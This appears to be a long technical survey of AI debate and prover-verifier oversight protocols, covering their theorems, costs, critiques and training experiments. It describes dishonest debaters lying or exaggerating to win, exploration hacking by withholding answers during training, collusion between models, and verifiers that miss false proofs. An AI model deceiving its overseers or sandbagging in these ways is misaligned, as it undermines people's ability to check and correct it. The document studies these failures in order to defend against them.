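The old definition used conditional probabilities, meaning the probability Bob gives each subclaim once he knows the answers to the earlier ones. It considered only estimates in which every conditional probability is close to the truth. Suppose a company's data are safe if at least one of three backups works, and all three work. If Bob gives each backup a 10% chance of failing regardless of the others, he gives the data only a 0.1% chance of being lost. Errors of 10 percentage points in the subclaims seem to have almost no effect on the claim.

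But Bob could say that the first backup has a 10% chance of failing and that, if it fails, the other two are certain to fail too. Each backup considered alone still has a 10% chance of failing, but by his estimates the chance of losing the data is now also 10%, a hundred times higher than before. The rules of the debate allow such estimates, but the old definition ignored them because Bob's conditional probabilities are far from the truth whenever the first backup fails.

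The corrected definition uses marginal probabilities, the probabilities of each subclaim considered alone. It requires the verdict to be stable regardless of how Bob's errors depend on one another. An honest Alice calculates the marginal probabilities from Bob's estimates and picks the subclaim where he is furthest from the truth.

The correction weakens the guarantee. The first version assumed that ρ was below 1, so errors would shrink as they moved up to the main claim. It also proposed achieving this stability by voting over independent pieces of evidence. With marginal probabilities, ρ can't be below 1 for any claim whose verdict depends on its subclaims, because Bob can always suppose that enough of them fail together. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that the smallest possible ρ equals fractional block sensitivity, a quantity from query complexity that a later debate protocol uses.

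### The theorems

Theorem 6.1 has two parts. For completeness, suppose that a way of splitting questions is 𝒜-provable and ρ-stable, each for all but a fraction γ of questions. Alice then has an honest strategy that earns at least

1/ρ^(*d*+1)

on average, on at least a fraction 1 − 2γ of the questions. This holds even if Bob has unlimited computing power.

For soundness, take any strategy for Alice, honest or not. Some strategy for Bob keeps her average payoff below

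(share of questions she answers correctly)/ρ^(*d*+1) + η.

The designer can make η as small as desired, but the size of Bob's circuit grows in proportion to *q* · 2^(3*q*) · *n* · *d*²/η², where *n* is the length of the question. Each gate in this circuit may run Alice's strategy.

Theorem 6.2 uses these bounds to show that, at an equilibrium where Alice commits to a strategy first and both debaters play close enough to their best, she answers more than a fraction 1 − 5ε of the questions correctly. Questions for which she has no provable and stable argument must be extremely rare, because she might lose about a full point on each. With ρ = 4 and *d* = 5, her guaranteed reward on any other question is only 1/4,096, so these exceptions must be rarer than about one question in 200,000 for the theorem to guarantee that she is right more than 95% of the time.

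### Why honesty earns a reward

The growing payments ensure that Bob can't profit by hiding his error at a lower level. Suppose Alice correctly answers yes, and Bob gives that answer a probability of only 20%. His error of 0.8 reduces Alice's initial payment by 0.8/4,096 on average. If her split is 4-stable, he can remain consistent in the next round only if his probability for some subclaim is off by at least 0.2. Alice picks that subclaim, and his error can then shrink to no less than 0.05.

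The table shows what Alice gains if Bob keeps each error as small as he can and then, at a particular check, gives accurate probabilities for the subclaims. At the last stage, the human's judgement reveals any remaining error.

| Stage | Weight | Bob's error on the current claim | Alice's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| First check | 1/1,024 | 0.8 | 0.00078 |
| Second check | 1/256 | 0.2 | 0.00078 |
| Third check | 1/64 | 0.05 | 0.00078 |
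| Fourth check | 1/16 | 0.0125 | 0.00078 |
| Fifth check | 1/4 | 0.0031 | 0.00078 |
| Human judgement | 1 | 0.00078 | 0.00078 |

Bob's error shrinks by a factor of four each round and the weight grows by the same factor, so he gains nothing by delaying his return to the truth. Whenever he returns, he loses four times as much as he saved at the start. He therefore does best by being accurate in every round, which leaves Alice with exactly 1/4,096.

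### Why lying does not

When Alice lies, Bob needs probabilities that she can't improve on, but he doesn't need to find the flaw. Suppose, over many questions, Alice picks subclaims that Bob gives a 90% probability, and 95% of them turn out to be true. Her choices then contain information Bob hasn't used, and she can gain by saying his estimates are too low. He can remove this gain by raising his probability for the subclaims she would pick.

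Brown-Cohen and colleagues construct Bob's strategy by repeating this kind of correction:

1. Bob starts by giving every combination of answers the same probability. Ten subclaims have 1,024 combinations.
2. The procedure looks for a test, built from a few runs of Alice's strategy, that can tell Bob's probabilities from the true answers. The average result of the test must differ by at least δ between the two.
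3. If such a test exists, the procedure shifts Bob's probabilities in the direction that the test indicates and adjusts them so that they still add up to 1.
4. The procedure repeats the second and third steps until no such test is left.

This is a form of online gradient descent, a standard method that improves an estimate in small steps. It stops after a number of corrections proportional to 2^*q*/δ². No simple test based on Alice's strategy can then distinguish Bob's probabilities from the truth, though they may still be far from it, as they were for the ten ranges.

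Alice's payment in each round is a test of this kind, so it averages less than 2δ. The only other money she can earn is the initial payment. Since Bob's first estimate is also indistinguishable from the truth, this payment depends on how often her answers are correct.

Nobody can run the procedure on hard questions, because the second step compares Bob's probabilities with the true answers, which could take exponential time to find. The proof shows only that a small enough circuit for Bob exists. Developers would have to rely on training to find one that plays about as well.

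### What it costs

Bob's circuit grows exponentially with *q*, the number of subclaims in each split. Adding one subclaim to each split multiplies the term 2^(3*q*) by eight, and with ten subclaims the term is about a billion. In the first version of the theorem, the term was 2^(2*q*). It is larger now because Bob states the probability of every combination of answers, so that Alice can calculate the marginal probabilities.

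Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe Bob's computing effort as comparable to Alice's, but this is true only if *q* and the other parameters are treated as constants. The soundness bound means little unless η is well below Alice's reward for honesty. With ten subclaims, ρ = 4, *d* = 5 and η at 1% of that reward, the formula gives more than 10²² gates for each bit of the question, ignoring constant factors. The complete tree of subclaims has only 100,000 claims at the bottom, so if Bob could settle each one, checking them all would take far less work.

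Longer debates don't necessarily change this comparison. If η stays at a fixed share of the reward, the formula grows as ρ^(2*d*), while the tree grows as *q*^*d*. The bound can therefore improve on a full search only if *q* is greater than ρ². When ρ is 4, that requires at least 17 subclaims, which makes 2^(3*q*) more than 2 × 10¹⁵. A sharper proof might give a much smaller circuit.

The protocol saves human effort more clearly, because the human judges one claim per debate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues estimate that training needs about ρ^*d* debates to produce a useful signal, which is 1,024 in the example. If Bob instead picked subclaims at random in an ordinary recursive debate, he would need about 100,000 debates to catch a single hidden flaw.

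### A guarantee on average

The soundness theorem concerns Alice's average payoff over a range of questions. Suppose neither debater can tell which of a thousand large numbers are composite, but both know that 70% of them are. Bob can estimate a 70% chance that each number is composite, and Alice can't profit from his errors, even though he is off by 30 or 70 percentage points every time. A judge who sees one of these debates still doesn't know whether the number in question is composite. The payoffs reward Alice for answering correctly over many questions, but the payoff from a single debate is only weak evidence about who was right.

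The equilibrium is a Stackelberg equilibrium because Bob's strategy depends on Alice's. His circuit runs her strategy to compute what she would do, so the proof must hold her strategy fixed while constructing his. If she then changes it, she may be able to exploit errors in his probabilities that her old strategy would have missed. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore recommend updating Bob several times during training for each update to Alice.

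The theorem doesn't guarantee that training will reach the equilibrium. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) report that they tried to train small language models on the protocol but did not get truthful reasoning.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues suspected that an average-case guarantee was the best possible. In October 2026, Li and colleagues presented a different protocol for the same class of problems. Its guarantee holds for every question, and honesty is a dominant strategy.

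### When a true argument is fragile

The soundness proof does not use stability. Bob's corrections work however Alice splits her claim, so she can't get a false answer rewarded by making her argument fragile. Without stability, however, an honest Alice may receive almost no reward for a correct answer.

Suppose Alice's argument is a proof in which ten subclaims must all hold at each of five levels, and the designer has set the payments to grow by a factor of four. Bob says that her true claim is certainly false and that exactly one of the ten subclaims is false. Alice knows that all ten are true, but his error on each is only 0.1. He repeats this at every level until his error is 0.00001. Alice earns 0.00001 in total, whereas a stable argument would have earned her at least 0.00024.

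If the payments grew by a factor of ten, she would regain her advantage, but her guaranteed reward would be only one millionth. Splitting the proof would have little benefit over checking every step.

Fragility therefore makes debate less useful but no less safe. A false answer still earns no reward, but some true answers earn none either, even if both debaters know they are correct. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that this may be acceptable for claims that rest on noisy evidence. Researchers who combine the results of many studies already check how much the conclusion changes if they leave one study out. For mathematical subclaims, where every step matters, the debaters could supply proofs that a program such as Lean can verify, and use debate for the other subclaims.

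### Does this solve the problem?

Beth Barnes, whose work with Christiano had identified obfuscated arguments, commented under Brown-Cohen and Irving's post. She admired the technical work but thought the paper's title, which promises to avoid obfuscation, was a bit misleading. She didn't think the result should greatly change anyone's opinion about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for methods that split claims. A judge could always be safe by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. The hard part is accepting long, fragile honest arguments while rejecting dishonest ones that look the same, and she didn't think the protocol could do this for the examples in her original account.

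Irving agreed with Barnes. According to the post, the paper offers one way to achieve stability but doesn't settle whether most questions have stable arguments in practice. Jacob Pfau, another debate researcher, questioned her assessment, arguing that most people familiar with obfuscated arguments should change their minds if they hadn't realised that the problem affects only completeness. Barnes replied that she had always seen it that way.

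This leaves little disagreement about what the theorem proves, but its usefulness depends on how often true claims have stable arguments, which is an empirical question. Barnes thinks true claims may usually have stable arguments, and that the honest debaters in the physics experiments may have failed to look for independent lines of evidence. But she also thinks exceptions are likely. For example, a model that has learned to translate a language without seeing any translations may translate a sentence correctly without having any argument for the translation that a human could follow.

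The correction partly answers one of Barnes's objections. She pointed out that the old definition required a claim's error to be smaller than the largest error in its subclaims, which excluded any argument in which errors add up. The new definition allows errors to grow by a factor of ρ at each level, but Alice's reward shrinks accordingly. She can now make an argument whose steps must all hold, but she still gets almost no reward for it.

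Irving added that Alice's arguments must be compact as well as stable, and that the requirement that she can answer her own subclaims is essential. Without it, she could re-encode a claim with polynomials, as in sum-check, and produce any number of independent checks that no debater could carry out.

Another commenter asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't. Irving replied that, like the original proposal for debate, the protocol relies on two equally capable debaters and on Bob being able to see Alice's thoughts or context.

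Charlie Steiner raised the case of a judge who believes claims that sound positive and doubts those that sound negative. Bob could predict this bias, but his probabilities might then contradict one another from round to round. If he keeps them consistent, he may disagree with the judge at the end. Alice can exploit either problem because she chooses the wording of the subclaims. Irving answered that such a bias might also distort the result if humans judged every claim in the tree.

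Pfau suggested a way to measure how often stable arguments exist. In the proposed test, debaters argue about whether a textbook uses one theorem to prove another, and only they can see the proof. A dishonest debater can offer a different valid proof, so an honest one has to rely on what makes a proof natural or clear. Pfau noted that it isn't obvious what independent evidence would look like here.

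### Open problems

AISI's research agenda lists ten open problems about debate, most of which concern this protocol. The list predates the correction, so its questions about conditional probabilities and about using independent evidence to make arguments stable need restating. Several others are unaffected.

Some open questions concern the resources the debaters need. AISI asks whether a better proof could remove any factors in the size of Bob's circuit, and whether a protocol could work with less computing power for both players. It suspects that constructing Bob's strategy takes exponential time in general, and asks for a proof of this or for natural assumptions under which polynomial time is enough. An honest Alice also needs accurate probabilities to know where Bob's error is largest, and nobody knows how far a protocol could relax this requirement.

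Unlike in earlier protocols, Bob can't present counterarguments or cross-examine Alice. AISI would like to restore both abilities without making the protocol vulnerable to obfuscated arguments again. It also asks whether Bob could block questions that exploit a judge's systematic errors, and whether similar theorems hold for oversight methods based on Bayesian inference.

Real arguments usually contain at least one fragile step. For example, Alice may restate a vague question before presenting her evidence, and if her restatement is wrong, all the evidence may be irrelevant. The theorems treat such steps as known to everyone, which AISI considers unrealistic for debates in ordinary language. AISI expects deliberate mistakes to do more harm than accidental ones, and hopes to prove that an argument can be less stable if the aim is only to prevent deliberate mistakes.

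A debater may also withhold its best answer during training so that training never reinforces it. Researchers call this exploration hacking. AISI suggests that a protocol could counter it by letting debaters propose improvements to answers that are correct but could be better.

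## Debate that rejects fragile arguments

Prover-estimator debate has two weaknesses. The judge learns little about a question from a single debate, and nobody knows how to construct the Bob that the theorem requires. In October 2026, Li and colleagues presented a protocol that avoids both by giving Bob a simpler job. Alice has to answer every subclaim she proposes. If a few wrong answers could overturn her verdict, she loses. Otherwise, Bob picks a subclaim at random. This works because an argument that passes the first test can support a false claim only if many of its subclaims are false.

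Three of the protocol's inventors, Li, Xun and Chen, had found and fixed the stability error in the earlier protocol. The running example is an AI agent doing a social science research project. The agent claims that a statistical assumption is justified. Everyone agrees that the assumption is justified if most of the published papers on the subject are correct and support it, but the reviewer has no time to read them all.

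### The rules

The designer chooses a sensitivity limit ρ and a number of levels *d*. Alice answers the main question yes or no, and each level then has four steps:

1. Alice splits the current claim into *q* subclaims and says whether each one is true.
2. An agreed program works out a verdict on the current claim from her answers. If this differs from what she has already said about the claim, she loses.
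3. Bob calculates how sensitive the verdict is to errors in her answers. If the sensitivity exceeds ρ, Alice loses.
4. Otherwise, Bob picks a subclaim at random, using probabilities that come from the same calculation. Alice must defend her answer to it at the next level.

After *d* levels, a human answers the question that remains, and Alice wins if her answer is the same.

The program may also reject a split, and then Alice loses. It should accept a split only if correct answers to the subclaims give the correct answer to the claim, and a human must be able to confirm this easily. In the example, someone has to agree that a majority of these papers would settle the claim.

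Bob never has to decide whether any of Alice's answers is right. He only has to understand how the verdict depends on them.

### Fractional block sensitivity

A sensitive block is a set of Alice's answers that would change the verdict if she reversed all of them at once. Suppose a claim holds if at least two of three subclaims are true, and Alice says that all three are. The verdict changes only if she reverses at least two answers, so the sensitive blocks are the three pairs and the full set.

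Fractional block sensitivity is the solution to a linear program, an optimisation problem in which the objective and the constraints are all simple weighted sums. It gives each sensitive block *B* a weight *w*_*B* of at least zero and asks for the largest possible total:

maximise Σ *w*_*B*, where the blocks containing any one subclaim have a total weight of at most 1.

In the example, each pair can have a weight of 1/2. Every subclaim belongs to two pairs, so the weights of those pairs add up to 1. The total weight of all the pairs is 3/2.

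Every linear program has a dual, a companion problem with the same optimal value. Here the dual gives a weight *t*ᵢ of at least zero to each subclaim instead of each block:

minimise Σ *t*ᵢ, where the subclaims in any one sensitive block have a total weight of at least 1.

A weight of 1/2 on each of the three subclaims meets this condition, because every block contains at least two of them. The total is again 3/2. No total in the original problem can exceed any total in the dual, so two solutions with the same total must both be optimal.

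*Low-Sensitivity Functions from Unambiguous Certificates* (2016) describes the original problem as packing, which assigns as much total weight to the blocks as possible without overloading any subclaim, and the dual as hitting, which places weight on the subclaims so that every block contains enough of it. The dual is essentially a quantity that Aaronson defined in 2008. According to *Rational degree is polynomially related to degree* (2026), he defined it through the expected number of entries that a randomised verifier must look up, which is close to what we need to know about a debate.

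Bob picks each subclaim with probability equal to its weight divided by the total weight, which is 1/3 for each subclaim in the example. If Alice's verdict is wrong, at least two of her answers are wrong, so Bob picks a wrong one with probability at least 2/3, which is 1 divided by the sensitivity.

Bob doesn't always check each subclaim with the same probability. Suppose a company may release some code if the licence allows it and at least two of three speed tests succeed, and Alice says that the licence allows it and all three tests succeeded. The dual gives the licence a weight of 1 and each test a weight of 1/2, for a total of 2.5. Bob therefore checks the licence 40% of the time and each test 20% of the time. If the licence forbids the release or two tests failed, he has at least a 40% chance of checking a false subclaim. With equal probabilities, he would catch a false claim about the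 licence only 25% of the time.

### Ninety-nine papers

Suppose there are 99 papers on the statistical assumption and Alice says that 66 of them support it. A majority needs 50, so her verdict is wrong only if at least 17 of those 66 answers are false. The dual gives each of the 66 papers a weight of 1/17 and the other 33 a weight of zero, since correcting mistakes about those would only strengthen her case. The sensitivity is 66/17, or about 3.9. If her verdict is wrong and Bob picks one of the 66 at random, he has at least a 17/66 chance, or about 26%, of finding one she misdescribed.

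If Alice says that only 50 papers support the assumption, one false answer is enough to overturn the verdict. Each of the 50 has a weight of 1, and the sensitivity is 50. With ρ set at 4, she loses even if all her answers are true.

Bob can prove to a judge that an argument is too fragile by showing a set of sensitive blocks whose weights add up to more than ρ. In this example, he can list the 50 papers as 50 separate blocks. He never needs more than *q* blocks, but finding them may be difficult. Ten subclaims have at most 1,023 possible blocks, and 99 have more than 10²⁹. Symmetry gives the answer at once for a majority vote, but Bob may be unable to solve the linear program for a complicated rule with many subclaims.

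When a claim requires all of its subclaims to be true, and Alice says they are, the sensitivity equals the number of subclaims. Any one of her answers could be false, so Bob can do no better than pick one at random to check. If Alice instead says that the claim is false because one particular subclaim is false, the sensitivity is only 1, because her conclusion depends on that answer alone, and Bob knows to check it. The same rule can therefore be fragile when Alice argues that a program is safe but not when she argues that it isn't.

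### How random choices catch a false claim

Theorem 4.2 states that if Alice's main answer is wrong, she loses with probability at least ρ^(−*d*), whatever strategy she uses. The proof follows the false claim down the tree.

Suppose Alice has answered the current claim wrongly. If her subclaims fail either check, she loses immediately. If they pass, reversing her wrong answers to the subclaims would make all her answers to them correct, and the program would then give the correct verdict, which is the opposite of hers. The subclaims she answered wrongly therefore form a sensitive block, so their dual weights add up to at least 1. The weights of all the subclaims add up to at most ρ, so Bob picks one of her wrong answers with probability at least 1/ρ.

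Alice then has to defend another false answer at the next level, where the same argument applies. After *d* levels, the chance that she has either lost or must defend a false answer to the human is at least (1/ρ)ᵈ.

The argument works even if nobody knows where the flaw is, Alice has unlimited computing power, and she changes her argument between runs. It requires only that she can't predict Bob's random choices.

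With ρ = 4 and *d* = 3, a single run catches a false claim with probability at least 1/64. The chance that 293 runs all miss it is below 1%. If Alice splits each claim into 99 subclaims, the full tree has 99³ = 970,299 questions at the bottom, but the human answers only one per run.

A higher limit lets Alice use more fragile arguments, but the judge then needs more runs. The table shows this trade-off for three levels of majority votes over 99 subclaims.

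| Limit ρ | Subclaims that Alice must say are true | Chance of catching a false claim in one run | Runs for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98 | 1/8 | 35 |
| 4 | 66 | 1/64 | 293 |
| 10 | 55 | 1/1,000 | 4,603 |
| 50 | 50 | 1/125,000 | About 576,000 |

At a limit of 50, Alice can win with the narrowest possible majority, but the human has to answer more than half as many questions as the tree contains. Deep trees also require many runs, about 4.8 million for a 99% chance with ρ = 4 and ten levels.

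The protocol also rejects the argument that a large number *N* is prime because none of ten ranges contains a factor. The argument has a sensitivity of 10 because all ten claims must hold, so Alice loses at once under a limit of 4. She could pass the check by splitting the possible factors into two ranges at a time, but three levels would leave her with eight ranges, each far too large for a human to search. With 1,024 levels she would reach single numbers, but the guaranteed chance of catching her would fall to 2⁻¹⁰²⁴. An honest Alice can't use this argument either, even when *N* is prime.

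### What one run does to incentives

Suppose Alice receives 1 for winning a run and 0 for losing. If she has a sturdy argument for the truth, honesty earns her 1, while a lie may earn her as much as 63/64 on average. The difference of 1/64 makes honesty the better choice if she cares only about winning and telling the truth takes no extra effort. She will lie if the effort of working out the right answer outweighs 1/64 of the reward, or if having people believe the false claim is worth slightly more than that to her.

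The judge can change this by repeating the debate and paying Alice only if she wins every run. After 293 runs, a lie earns at most 0.01 on average. Alternatively, the judge can run the debate once and set a larger penalty. A single run is like a random audit that detects a lie one time in 64, so to deter Alice, the penalty must be more than 63 times what she gains from an undetected lie. The human then gives one answer instead of 293, but this works only if Alice cares about a penalty of that size.

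Without repetition, Alice also has a reason to exaggerate. Suppose 50 of the 99 papers support the assumption. Her main claim is true, but she is certain to lose if she describes the papers honestly. If she says that 66 support it, 16 of her answers are false and her argument passes the check. Bob picks one of the false answers with probability 16/66, and the theorem guarantees only a 1/16 chance of catching it in the two levels that remain, so she may lose as few as one run in 66. Over 293 runs, the chance of catching her rises to about 99%.

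When Li and colleagues call honesty a dominant strategy, they assume that Alice has a sturdy argument and that the debate has enough runs. An honest Alice then wins with certainty whatever Bob does, and a Bob who follows the rules almost certainly beats any Alice who defends a false claim. In a single run, Bob might do better by breaking the rules if he knew which answer was false, because he could pick that one instead of choosing at random.

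### What Alice has to know

By the completeness theorem, an honest Alice wins every run if she can split the claim into a tree of subclaims and work out the correct answer to each one, provided that every split has a sensitivity of at most ρ when all the answers are correct.

The last condition is demanding because Bob might pick any subclaim that carries weight. Alice therefore needs the right answer for each of these subclaims, not just a general impression that most of the papers support her. She must also be right in whatever she then says about the paper Bob picks.

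Small mistakes can make an honest Alice lose more often than a skilled liar. If she is wrong about 1% of the subclaims that Bob might pick at each of three levels, she can lose almost 3% of runs, while a skilled liar may lose only 1.6%. A judge who counted defeats would then rank the liar above her. If Alice instead gets every subclaim right but fails to predict the human's final answer in 1% of runs, she has only about a 5% chance of winning all 293 runs.

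The protocol saves Alice less work than it saves the human. With three levels and 99 subclaims per claim, she gives 297 answers per run. If she starts afresh in each of 293 runs, she gives 87,021 answers, about a tenth of the 970,299 questions at the bottom of the tree. The doubly-efficient protocol could settle the same claim with a single question to the human, but both debaters would have to work through all 970,299 questions.

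### Compared with prover-estimator debate

The two protocols offer different guarantees, but they handle the same class of problems because the stability that Brown-Cohen and colleagues require is equivalent to a limit on fractional block sensitivity.

| | Prover-estimator debate | Debate with a sensitivity check |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's job | Give probabilities for the subclaims | Measure sensitivity and pick a subclaim at random |
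| Who picks the next subclaim | Alice | Bob |
| What happens to false claims | On average over many questions, they don't pay | On every question, Bob catches them with probability at least ρ^(−*d*) |
| Equilibrium | Stackelberg, with Alice committing to a strategy before Bob | Dominant strategies, with enough runs |

The worst-case guarantee matters most to a judge who cares about one particular answer, because Alice has to defend each answer separately. If her answer to a question is wrong, she has less than a 1% chance of winning 293 runs about it. If she loses, she may have lied, or she may have lacked a sturdy argument for the truth.

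Bob picks at random, so unlike the estimator, he doesn't have to adapt to the particular Alice he faces. His job can also take much less computation. With 99 subclaims, the size of the earlier Bob's circuit includes a term, 2^(3*q*), that exceeds 10⁸⁹. For a majority vote, the new Bob only has to divide one number by another.

A trusted program could take over Bob's job if it can solve the linear program. Nobody would then have to assume that a second AI model is honest, and Alice would have no opponent to collude with. The result would resemble the single-prover protocols for robust computations, such as the one in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026). Robustness corresponds to the special case in which every answer has the same dual weight. Those protocols don't require a truthful prover either, but they need a full description of the computation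 in advance, whereas here Alice can devise her subclaims as the debate proceeds.

Li and colleagues expect training to be much more stable when honesty is a dominant strategy, but they report no experiments. Training can also fail to find the best strategy. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) study debaters who don't know the judge's rule and must learn it from verdicts on a series of questions. They construct problems that opposing debaters can never learn, although debaters who cooperate to find the truth make only a constant number of mistakes.

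Occasional errors by the judge can also do disproportionate harm. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the right answer after each attempt, a few wrong labels add only about one mistake each in the long run. Lechner and colleagues prove that in learning by debate, even the best possible learner's mistakes can outnumber the faulty verdicts by any constant factor.

### Why no checker can ask far fewer questions

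Li and colleagues also prove that nobody can check the same tree with far fewer questions. They treat the judge and an honest Bob as one checker, which sees the whole tree, can talk to Alice without limit and asks at most *m* questions. If every split has a sensitivity of at least ρ when all the answers are correct, then another possible set of human answers reverses the main verdict but changes the checker's probability of accepting by at most *m*/ρ^*d*.

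For example, suppose the tree has one level, 66 of the 99 papers really support the assumption, and the checker asks about two papers. If we choose 17 of the 66 at random, any given paper is among the 17 with probability at most 17/66, so the checker asks about at least one of them with probability at most 34/66, or about 52%. This is an average over all possible sets of 17, so there is at least one set that the checker has at least a 48% chance of missing. If the human rejected exactly the papers in that set, the majority would go the other way, but the checker would notice only if it asked about one of them.

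With more levels, the proof picks a block of subclaims that the checker is unlikely to examine, then another such block within each of those subclaims, and so on down to the human's answers. Each level reduces the checker's chance of noticing by another factor of ρ.

To give the right verdict with probability 99% in both cases, the checker needs at least 0.98ρ^*d* questions. With ρ = 4 and *d* = 3, the minimum is 63, so the protocol's 293 is less than five times the minimum. The theorem applies to a given tree, so Alice may be able to reduce the number of questions by finding a less fragile argument for the same claim.

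One premise of the lower bound is that all the questions at the bottom of the tree are different. If a claim had 99 subclaims that all came down to the same question, the human could settle them with one answer.

The other premise is that human judgement is a black box, so the checker can learn an answer only by asking for it. The count of questions includes anything Bob looks up for himself. The doubly-efficient protocol asks the human only one question, but it doesn't contradict the theorem because its Bob has to know what the human would say about all the others. Li and colleagues suggest that a better protocol might use what Bob already knows, or Alice's limited computing power.

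Another way past the bound would be to use structure in human judgement. Sum-check uses the structure of formulas, but Li and colleagues think it implausible that anyone could do the same for people, since that would more or less require reading the code behind their judgements. Weaker structure might still help. If 30 of the papers rely on the same survey, a human who finds that the survey is worthless has learned something about all 30, but in the proof, the human's answers about them can vary independently.

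## Training models to prove and to check

In the protocols described so far, a designer writes the verifier's rules and proves that they work. A reviewer judging whether code meets a plain-English specification may have no such rules. Machine-learning researchers have therefore tried training the verifier by having it play repeatedly against a prover and adjusting both. A trained verifier may find a useful test that no designer thought of, but training doesn't produce a proof that the test is sound.

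### Who commits first

*Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes a game in which two neural networks, a prover and a verifier, work on yes-or-no questions. The prover sends one message, and the verifier then gives a probability that the answer is yes. The verifier's penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the right answer. The prover's penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the verifier gave to "yes", whatever the right answer is. The two networks therefore have the same aim when the right answer is yes and opposite aims when it is no.

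A strategy in this game is a rule for responding to any question, and a network stores this rule in its weights. Anil and colleagues compare eight versions of the game, which differ in who chooses a strategy first and when the players see the question.

| Order of play | Versions | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The verifier chooses its strategy after seeing the question | 4 | It adopts the rule "always say yes" or "always say no", whichever is right for that question |
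| The prover chooses first, then the verifier, and the question comes last | 1 | The prover's messages reveal nothing |
| Both choose at once, and the question comes last | 1 | The verifier may ignore the prover |
| The verifier chooses before the prover and before seeing the question | 2 | Nothing: the equilibria are exactly the valid proof systems |

A prover that has to commit first does best by revealing nothing. Suppose the answer to half of the questions is yes. If the prover's messages reveal the answers, the verifier might say "yes" with probability 99% when the answer is yes and 1% when it is no. The prover's average penalty is then about 2.3, nearly all of it from the questions whose answer is no. If the messages reveal nothing, the verifier can do no better than to say "yes" with probability 50% every time, and the penalty is 0.69.

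If the verifier commits first, it can adopt a rule that accepts only valid proofs, and the prover's best reply is to supply a valid proof whenever one exists. If both choose at once, this is still an equilibrium, but there is also one in which the verifier ignores every message, like the meaningless talk in Crawford and Sobel's model. The result for a verifier that commits first also depends on restricting the players' strategies, for example by not letting the prover randomise. Hammond and Adam-Day's counterexample arises when these restrictions are relaxed.

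In the simplest experiment, the prover sees a 0 or a 1 and is trained to make the verifier output 1. Like Grossman's apple seller, it can prove what it saw or send a message that reveals nothing, but it can't fake a proof. Anil and colleagues prove that if both players learn at once, ordinary gradient descent leads to the right outcome, in which the verifier outputs 1 only when it receives proof of a 1. If the prover leads, it learns to send only uninformative messages.

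A second experiment uses images that are 10 by 10 grids of red and blue squares, with a plus sign in each image. The verifier has to determine whether the plus is a particular colour, but it can look at only part of the image, and the prover suggests which part. After training, the prover pointed to the plus when it was the right colour and otherwise to the most convincing patch it could find.

High accuracy during training doesn't show that a verifier is checking proofs. It may have noticed some habit of the prover's, a "tell", that happens to go with false claims. Anil and colleagues therefore froze the verifier and went on training the prover against it. They also used an optimiser to search directly for messages that the verifier would accept. In the image task, the verifier rejected every false claim from the retrained prover and 99% of those backed by optimised messages. A verifier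 that had trained with a fully cooperative prover accepted every false claim. (The tables call these figures precision, but a verifier that accepts every true claim can't have a precision of zero. They must be the share of false claims rejected, as the captions indicate.)

Anil and colleagues acknowledge that the verifier may accept false proofs that their search didn't find. Such proofs may also exist for Kilian's protocol, but a prover could find one only by breaking a hash function that many experts have attacked. For a trained verifier, the only evidence that false proofs are hard to find is that a few searches failed.

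### Neural interactive proofs

Hammond and Adam-Day put such games into a common framework. Agents send messages through channels, each agent sees only the channels it belongs to, and a fixed schedule determines who may speak when. A designer can separate two provers by giving them different channels, or allow questioning by adding rounds. The table shows which problems the main protocols could solve with ideal players.

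| Protocol | Provers | Exchange | Claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anil and colleagues' game | One | One message, then a verdict | NP |
| Merlin–Arthur classifier | Two, in competition | Two rounds | MA |
| Debate | Two, in competition | Many rounds | PSPACE |
| Neural interactive proof | One | Many rounds | PSPACE |
| The same with two provers | Two, kept apart | Many rounds | NEXP |

Hammond and Adam-Day's equivalence between valid proof systems and approximate Stackelberg equilibria also holds with two separated provers, if the equilibrium allows the provers to share a plan and random numbers in advance. They also design versions that reveal nothing beyond the verdict, by adding a second verifier that tries to learn more and a simulator that tries to produce the same conversation without the prover. For these versions, they prove only that an equilibrium is a valid proof system.

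These theorems concern worst-case error, whereas training usually minimises the average error on a sample. If one code change in 100,000 has a certain kind of bug, there is about a 90% chance that a sample of 10,000 changes contains no example of it, so the verifier may never learn to catch it.

Hammond and Adam-Day suggest two ways to close this gap. The first works for problems regular enough that the worst case in a large sample resembles the true worst case, and a verifier that does well on average also does well in the worst case. For other problems, a designer can add an adversary that looks for the true claim and the false claim on which the verifier does worst. This game has the same equilibria as the worst-case game, but the adversary must be able to produce any possible input, and someone must know the right answer for each.

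Their first experiment uses 10,000 small random graphs, with about ten points each, and the task is to decide whether two of them are isomorphic. They limited the verifier's network so that it couldn't solve the task alone. With one prover and several rounds, the verifier learned to classify valid instances almost perfectly. Anil and colleagues' game, debate and the version with two separated provers brought no improvement, even though the two-prover protocol can settle the most problems in theory. A simple method for this task is for the verifier to pick a point in one graph and ask the prover for the matching point in the other. The verifier can't ask questions in Anil and colleagues' game, and Hammond and Adam-Day think that a second prover makes the method harder to learn.

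The second experiment resembles the code review case. For each of many programming problems, Hammond and Adam-Day took two correct solutions and had OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini insert a subtle bug into one of them. The median bug took only seven edits. GPT-4o-mini also acted as the verifier, and the more capable GPT-4o as the prover. The researchers fine-tuned both models, which are now old, over eight rounds on transcripts in which the verifier had reached the right verdict.

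Every protocol did somewhat better than a verifier trained alone. Questioning one prover or two separated provers helped most, raising accuracy by around 11%. To estimate worst-case performance, Hammond and Adam-Day ran each test case ten times and counted the cases where the verifier was wrong every time. Most protocols did much better than the lone verifier on this measure, and the protocol with two separated provers did best.

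This measure is lenient, because a verifier that is wrong about some program 80% of the time has only an 11% chance of being wrong ten times in a row. It also covers only the provers from training.

Part of the improvement may also have come from the training method. The fine-tuning data included only correct verdicts, so the lone verifier and the judge in debate, which accepted few programs at the start, learned to accept even fewer. When Hammond and Adam-Day replaced some of the verifier's guesses with the true answer, the lone verifier became much more accurate, while the protocols' average accuracy changed little. Worst-case performance improved for every protocol, especially debate. Hammond and Adam-Day acknowledge that their training didn't use the methods for reaching a Stackelberg equilibrium or minimising worst-case loss, so their theorems don't cover the models they trained.

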